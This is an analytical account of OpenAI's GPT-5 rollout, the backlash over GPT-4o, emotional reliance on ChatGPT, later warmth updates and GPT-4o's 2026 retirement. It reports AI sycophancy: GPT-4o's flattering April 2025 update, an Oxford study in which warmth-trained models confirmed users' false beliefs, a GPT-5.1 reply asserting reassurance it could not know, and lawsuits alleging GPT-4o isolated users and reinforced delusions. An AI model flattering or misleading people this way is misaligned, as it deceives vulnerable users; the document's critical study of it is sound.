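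The October publication partly supports Altman's claim about measurement. OpenAI could search its users' conversations for signs of despair, which no broadcaster or game company could have done with its customers. But OpenAI was only then adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models, more than two months after Altman's post. In more than 1,000 test conversations about emotional reliance, the mid-August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the new version. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the percentages don't represent ordinary use.

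OpenAI had also not measured whether people's satisfaction with life rose over years, which Altman said mattered most. Its study with MIT lasted a month, and the October estimates were counts of warning signs in conversations. ChatGPT could ask people about their goals, as Altman suggested, but a person who depends on a chatbot for approval may not tell it frankly whether it is doing them good. Asking users what they liked had already misled OpenAI in April.

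### Who should judge users' reliance

Altman promised to push back on users, which raises the question of who decides what they "really want". Some protesters had already rejected the idea that OpenAI should decide this for them. The user who wrote about the tyrannical parent imagined OpenAI saying "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

Altman's best answer is the phrase "however they define it", which lets users define well-being for themselves. ChatGPT can also push back without overruling the user. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5's launch, says that when a user asks whether to leave their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them weigh the decision rather than make it for them.

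This works as long as users can ignore the advice, which they could not do once OpenAI began sending their messages to a different model in September. It also fails for the people Altman worried about most, those who drift away from their own goals without noticing. Someone else has to notice for them, and even experts often disagree. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Altman's other warning sign, wanting to use ChatGPT less and feeling unable to, is easier to apply because users can recognise it themselves.

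A related complaint is that Altman answered dissatisfied customers with a discussion of mental illness. He mentioned the removal in one parenthesis and spent most of the post on fragility, delusion and dependence. Some readers then made a similar distinction between protesters who seemed unwell and those with practical complaints. Daring Fireball wrote "These people need help" about those who mourned GPT-4o, but "This complaint, I get" about the subscriber who had lost a set of working tools.

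In Altman's defence, he wrote that most users can tell fiction from reality and that heavy reliance can be good, so he did not diagnose the protesters. But they do not divide neatly into customers and patients. The popular Reddit post about anxiety and depression that Platformer quoted opened by calling the launch "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history", which is a customer's complaint. Someone can be attached to a product and still have a fair grievance about losing it without notice. Altman's post would have been fairer if he had apologised to both groups for the lack of warning, which had nothing to do with anyone's state of mind.

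Critics also doubted that OpenAI could fairly judge users' reliance on its own product. TechRadar accused Altman of preaching "while benefiting from the chaos", and once GPT-4o was behind a paywall, some of the attached users were paying for it. Turley replied, in his interview with Heath, that subscriptions, unlike social media's business model, give OpenAI no reason to act against its users' interests. He regarded users calling ChatGPT their only friend as an unintended "side effect" that OpenAI needed to study.

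OpenAI had made the same argument on 4 August, when it wrote that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. But it added that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. That measure does not distinguish between a lonely person who cannot stay away and someone who finds ChatGPT useful. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in April, test users were more likely to come back daily to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

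OpenAI still faced pressure to increase use after the backlash. In October, the same month OpenAI published its estimates and Altman announced looser restrictions, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo sent with the declaration set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Turley had also declined to rule out advertising when Heath asked, and advertising would give OpenAI a direct reason to care how much time people spend on ChatGPT.

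None of this means that OpenAI wants its users to be dependent. It made GPT-5 less flattering although it knew that this might make users somewhat less satisfied, and lawsuits give it a strong reason to avoid harm. But it defined unhealthy reliance, chose the sample and reported the result, all while trying to raise daily use. Turley told Heath that he judged ChatGPT by whether he could recommend it "unequivocally and with confidence" to someone who was struggling, and that he wanted to get to an unequivocal yes.

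## Making GPT-5 warmer and retiring GPT-4o, August 2025–2026

While subscribers were using GPT-4o again, OpenAI tried to give GPT-5 the qualities they liked in the older model. It adjusted the tone of its default model several times over the next six months, and in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again.

### The update of August 2025

On 15 August, OpenAI announced on X that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. In the post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI called the changes subtle and said users would notice "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" or "Great start" rather than flattery.

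The rollout had probably begun the evening before. According to The Verge's account of the dinner on 14 August, excerpted in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*, OpenAI pushed the update about an hour before the reporters sat down. That fits the warning in the post on X that the changes might take up to a day to reach everyone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have no entry for the update.

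OpenAI also wrote that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's earlier personality. It had published rates of sycophantic replies when it launched GPT-5, but this time it gave no figures, and its post did not explain what the tests counted as sycophantic or who judged the answers. Those details matter because a test of whether a model gives in to false claims can miss empty praise, such as "Good question" in reply to a poor question, when the rest of the answer is correct. Comparing each version only with the one before can also miss increases that are too small to detect individually but may add up over several versions.

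Some users had preferred the plainer GPT-5. One who replied to the post wanted a model that would "dispense information parsimoniously", and another complained that OpenAI was now building GPT-5 for people who get attached to AI. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer about to release a product built on GPT-5 reported that "Great question!" had started appearing in API answers. The developer said they had grown "quite attached" to the previous week's clinical tone. They also said the phrase might be a one-off, and another participant had seen nothing similar, so the report is weak evidence that the change spread beyond ChatGPT.

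### From Altman's October promise to GPT-5.2

In a post on 14 October, Altman promised a new version of ChatGPT within weeks, with a personality "more like what people liked about 4o". Global Nerdy's *OpenAI finally figured out what REALLY we want in an AI chatbot* reproduces the post. Altman said anyone who wanted a chatbot that used a lot of emojis or acted like a friend could have one, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing" (trying to maximise use). At the August dinner, he had already predicted that some AI companies would tune their products to grab attention and said OpenAI would not, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025).

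Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health problems, and that this had made it worse for many users without them. He said the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. In December it would also allow erotica for verified adults.

The timing drew criticism. Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI was under scrutiny over cases of so-called AI psychosis. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) noted that California's governor had introduced rules for chatbots the same week. Sherwood News quoted Missouri senator Josh Hawley, who asked sarcastically whether being restrictive was why ChatGPT had been "recommending kids harm and kill themselves".

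Altman's post gave no evidence that OpenAI had mitigated anything. The October test results that OpenAI published 13 days later give his claim some support, but they could not show that fewer users were coming to harm. On the day it published the results, OpenAI also added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. ChatGPT could therefore act like a friend, but OpenAI did not want it to replace other people.

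OpenAI released the promised version on 12 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the new fast model as "warmer by default and more conversational" and compares how GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 reply to a stressed user who asks for tips. GPT-5 goes straight to a list of techniques, while GPT-5.1 first writes "I’ve got you, Ron" and tells him that his stress is normal.

OpenAI also added three preset personalities, Professional, Candid and Quirky. It kept the default, Friendly and Efficient styles, and left Nerdy and Cynical unchanged. A limited number of users could adjust how warm or concise answers were and how many emojis they used. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, explained in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that "one default clearly can’t meet everyone’s needs", a claim supported by the August dispute over "Good question".

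The next model, GPT-5.2, had a more professional tone, and users complained again, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. On 19 December, OpenAI introduced settings that let users turn warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists up or down. On 22 January 2026 it rewrote the system prompt to make GPT-5.2's default personality "more conversational", and on 10 February it made the model's replies "more measured and grounded in tone". OpenAI's descriptions are too vague to tell whether the February change undid part of the January one.

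OpenAI did not introduce erotica in December and was still testing an adult mode in February 2026. Simo described the mode as allowing emotionally intimate conversations and not as pornography.

### Whether warmth brings sycophancy with it

A model can in principle be warm without being sycophantic, just as a kind friend can say that a business plan is bad, but training may link the two traits. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic was an attempt to improve the model's default personality.

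In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write warmer answers and compared each with its original. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks involving facts, conspiracy theories and medical advice. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user's message expressed sadness. Yet they did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks.

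This is good evidence that training for warmth alone makes models less truthful, though a company that also rewards accuracy might avoid this. A convincing test would involve an upset user who believes something false. OpenAI's assurance that the model "has the same capabilities" under every preset personality is not enough, because the Oxford models also kept their general capabilities while becoming less truthful.

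One of OpenAI's examples for GPT-5.1 shows how warmth can affect content. A user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answers that most people "probably" did not. GPT-5.1 says "no, they didn’t" and suggests that colleagues probably respected the user for carrying on. The newer answer is more comforting, but the model had no way of knowing what the colleagues thought. This is a single example that OpenAI chose for an announcement, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

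In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) examined the protesters' claim that the newer models had lost their empathy by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small member of the GPT-5 family. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to the chatbot. Each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies in total. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on six measures. The table gives the average scores for the three most relevant measures.

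| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.115). In the mental health conversations alone they were statistically significant (p = 0.023), but GPT-4o scored lowest there. The safety differences were clearer. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini did worse on advice about panic attacks, scoring 7.64 against GPT-4o's 9.68. The researchers describe GPT-4o as cautious but prone to miss crises, and GPT-5-mini as alert but sometimes too ready to advise.

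The safety results are more persuasive than the conclusion about empathy. All three models scored close to the top of the empathy scale, which leaves little room for differences. The researchers also instructed every model to "be warm", which may have hidden the difference in default manner people were complaining about. Their definition of empathy includes validating the user's feelings, so a flattering reply could score well, and they did not measure sycophancy separately. No human experts checked the scores, and the scoring software belongs to a company founded by one of the researchers.

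Keeman and Keeman may not have tested the version of GPT-4o that people missed. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that the latest fixed version of GPT-4o in the API dates from November 2024, while ChatGPT moved on to later versions. Developers could get those only as chatgpt-4o-latest, and Keeman and Keeman call their model just GPT-4o.

The researchers suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more in quality than GPT-5-mini's. The empathy scores support this only slightly. GPT-4o's scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, but o4-mini's varied even more, and few people mourned o4-mini. The researchers reply that ordinary users rarely talked to o4-mini, which is plausible, but their explanation remains untested.

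### The second retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It said this was because the personality improvements GPT-4o's users had asked for were "now in place" in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and because "only 0.1%" of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

OpenAI did not say how many people that percentage represented. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. Alex Heath, in Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup*, estimated roughly 800,000, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. A daily total seems more appropriate because OpenAI was describing choices made "each day", but the estimate of 100 million may be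 wrong.

The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could use it. OpenAI referred to "users" in general, and most ChatGPT users were on the free plan, where GPT-4o had not been available since August. If 5% of all users had access to it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. The daily figure also leaves out subscribers who used GPT-4o once a week.

OpenAI had also lowered the number itself by making other models the default and by using safety routing that diverted many emotional messages from GPT-4o. Still, under any plausible assumption most subscribers were using newer models, so OpenAI was right that GPT-4o had become a minority choice. The figure doesn't measure how much the model mattered to those who still used it.

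The periods OpenAI gave for other models provide a standard for judging Altman's August promise of plenty of notice.

| Model and product | Announced | Removal date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking, ChatGPT | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 93 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest, API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
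| GPT-4.5, ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3, ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

GPT-4o's users, who had protested about losing the model without warning, got the shortest notice in the table. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers got 64 days, since they could keep using it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI now promises developers at least six months' notice for generally available models. It may give as little as two weeks' notice for preview models, which it advises developers not to rely on for critical work.

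In OpenAI's defence, subscribers had kept GPT-4o for six months after its return, and the company said it had brought the model back for people who needed more time to move to others. But it had set no end date, so subscribers could not plan for one. In November, OpenAI told developers that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest in mid-February. It could have warned ChatGPT subscribers then that GPT-4o's future was in doubt.

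### The response to protesters

Users protested again. On Friday 6 February, while Altman was on the live podcast TBPN, host Jordi Hays told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman replied that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more" and "no longer an abstract concept". He did not discuss the retirement. In August he had reversed OpenAI's decision within a day, but this time he treated the protest as an example of a wider problem.

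Simo gave a fuller answer on a podcast that Heath co-hosts. She regarded attachment to AI as inevitable, comparing it to people's attachment to pets, but distinguished it from dependency. She said ChatGPT now blocked replies that encouraged users into an exclusive relationship with it, and would not tell them outright whether to leave a spouse. She called the assumption that attachment is always harmful "a very privileged position", usually held by people with strong social networks. She had asked her team to study whether the assumption was true.

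Both sides could point to serious cases. *Sources* quotes a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt and calls its removal "evil". It also reports 13 consolidated lawsuits, which include allegations that GPT-4o isolated users, reinforced delusions and encouraged people who were suicidal. Neither the testimony nor the allegations show how often the model helped or harmed people.

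Some users tried to keep the model by building their own versions through the API. Another told reporters that she had moved her chatbot's memories to Claude, a competing chatbot made by Anthropic. Users who moved to GPT-5.1 soon had to switch again, because OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after releasing it.

### What remained of GPT-4o in late 2026

In the January announcement, OpenAI wrote that there were no changes to the API "at this time". That was true of most versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API four days after the model left ChatGPT, as already scheduled. Wu found in August 2026 that OpenAI had never released a fixed version of it. Developers could still use the fixed version from November 2024, but not the later model that ChatGPT's users had known. OpenAI also scheduled the original May 2024 version for removal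 from the API on 23 October 2026, about two weeks after it began rolling out GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 7 October.

Some protesters therefore asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable computers could run it. OpenAI had no general objection to releasing weights, since it had released those of two other models on 5 August 2025, two days before it first removed GPT-4o. Neither its January announcement nor its help page on the retirement mentions the request. OpenAI would have reasons to refuse, since it could not undo a release or apply its safety routing to the released model, which is at the centre of 13 lawsuits.

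Requests for open weights were a small part of the campaign. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort them by theme, reason and demand. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 976 (3.5%) asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes open weights. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, at a higher level than in August 2025.

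The most common theme, in 15.3% of the posts clear enough to classify, was how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could trust it. Experiences with GPT-4o came second, at 14.9%. In posts that made a demand, people asked OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions (46%) slightly more often than to keep or restore GPT-4o (42%). Remarks by staff probably made the distrust worse. In a November 2025 post that he later deleted, the employee known as roon had called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon.

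Like the earlier studies of posts, these figures describe campaigners, not ChatGPT users in general. The lead of trust over personal experience is too small to rely on, because the model that sorted the posts could not assign 23% of them to any theme. Wu has checked the sorting by reason, on 200 posts with one human reader, but not yet the sorting by theme or demand. The large number of demands for accountability is more reliable than the exact ranking, and it suggests that many campaigners would not have been satisfied with GPT-4o's return alone.
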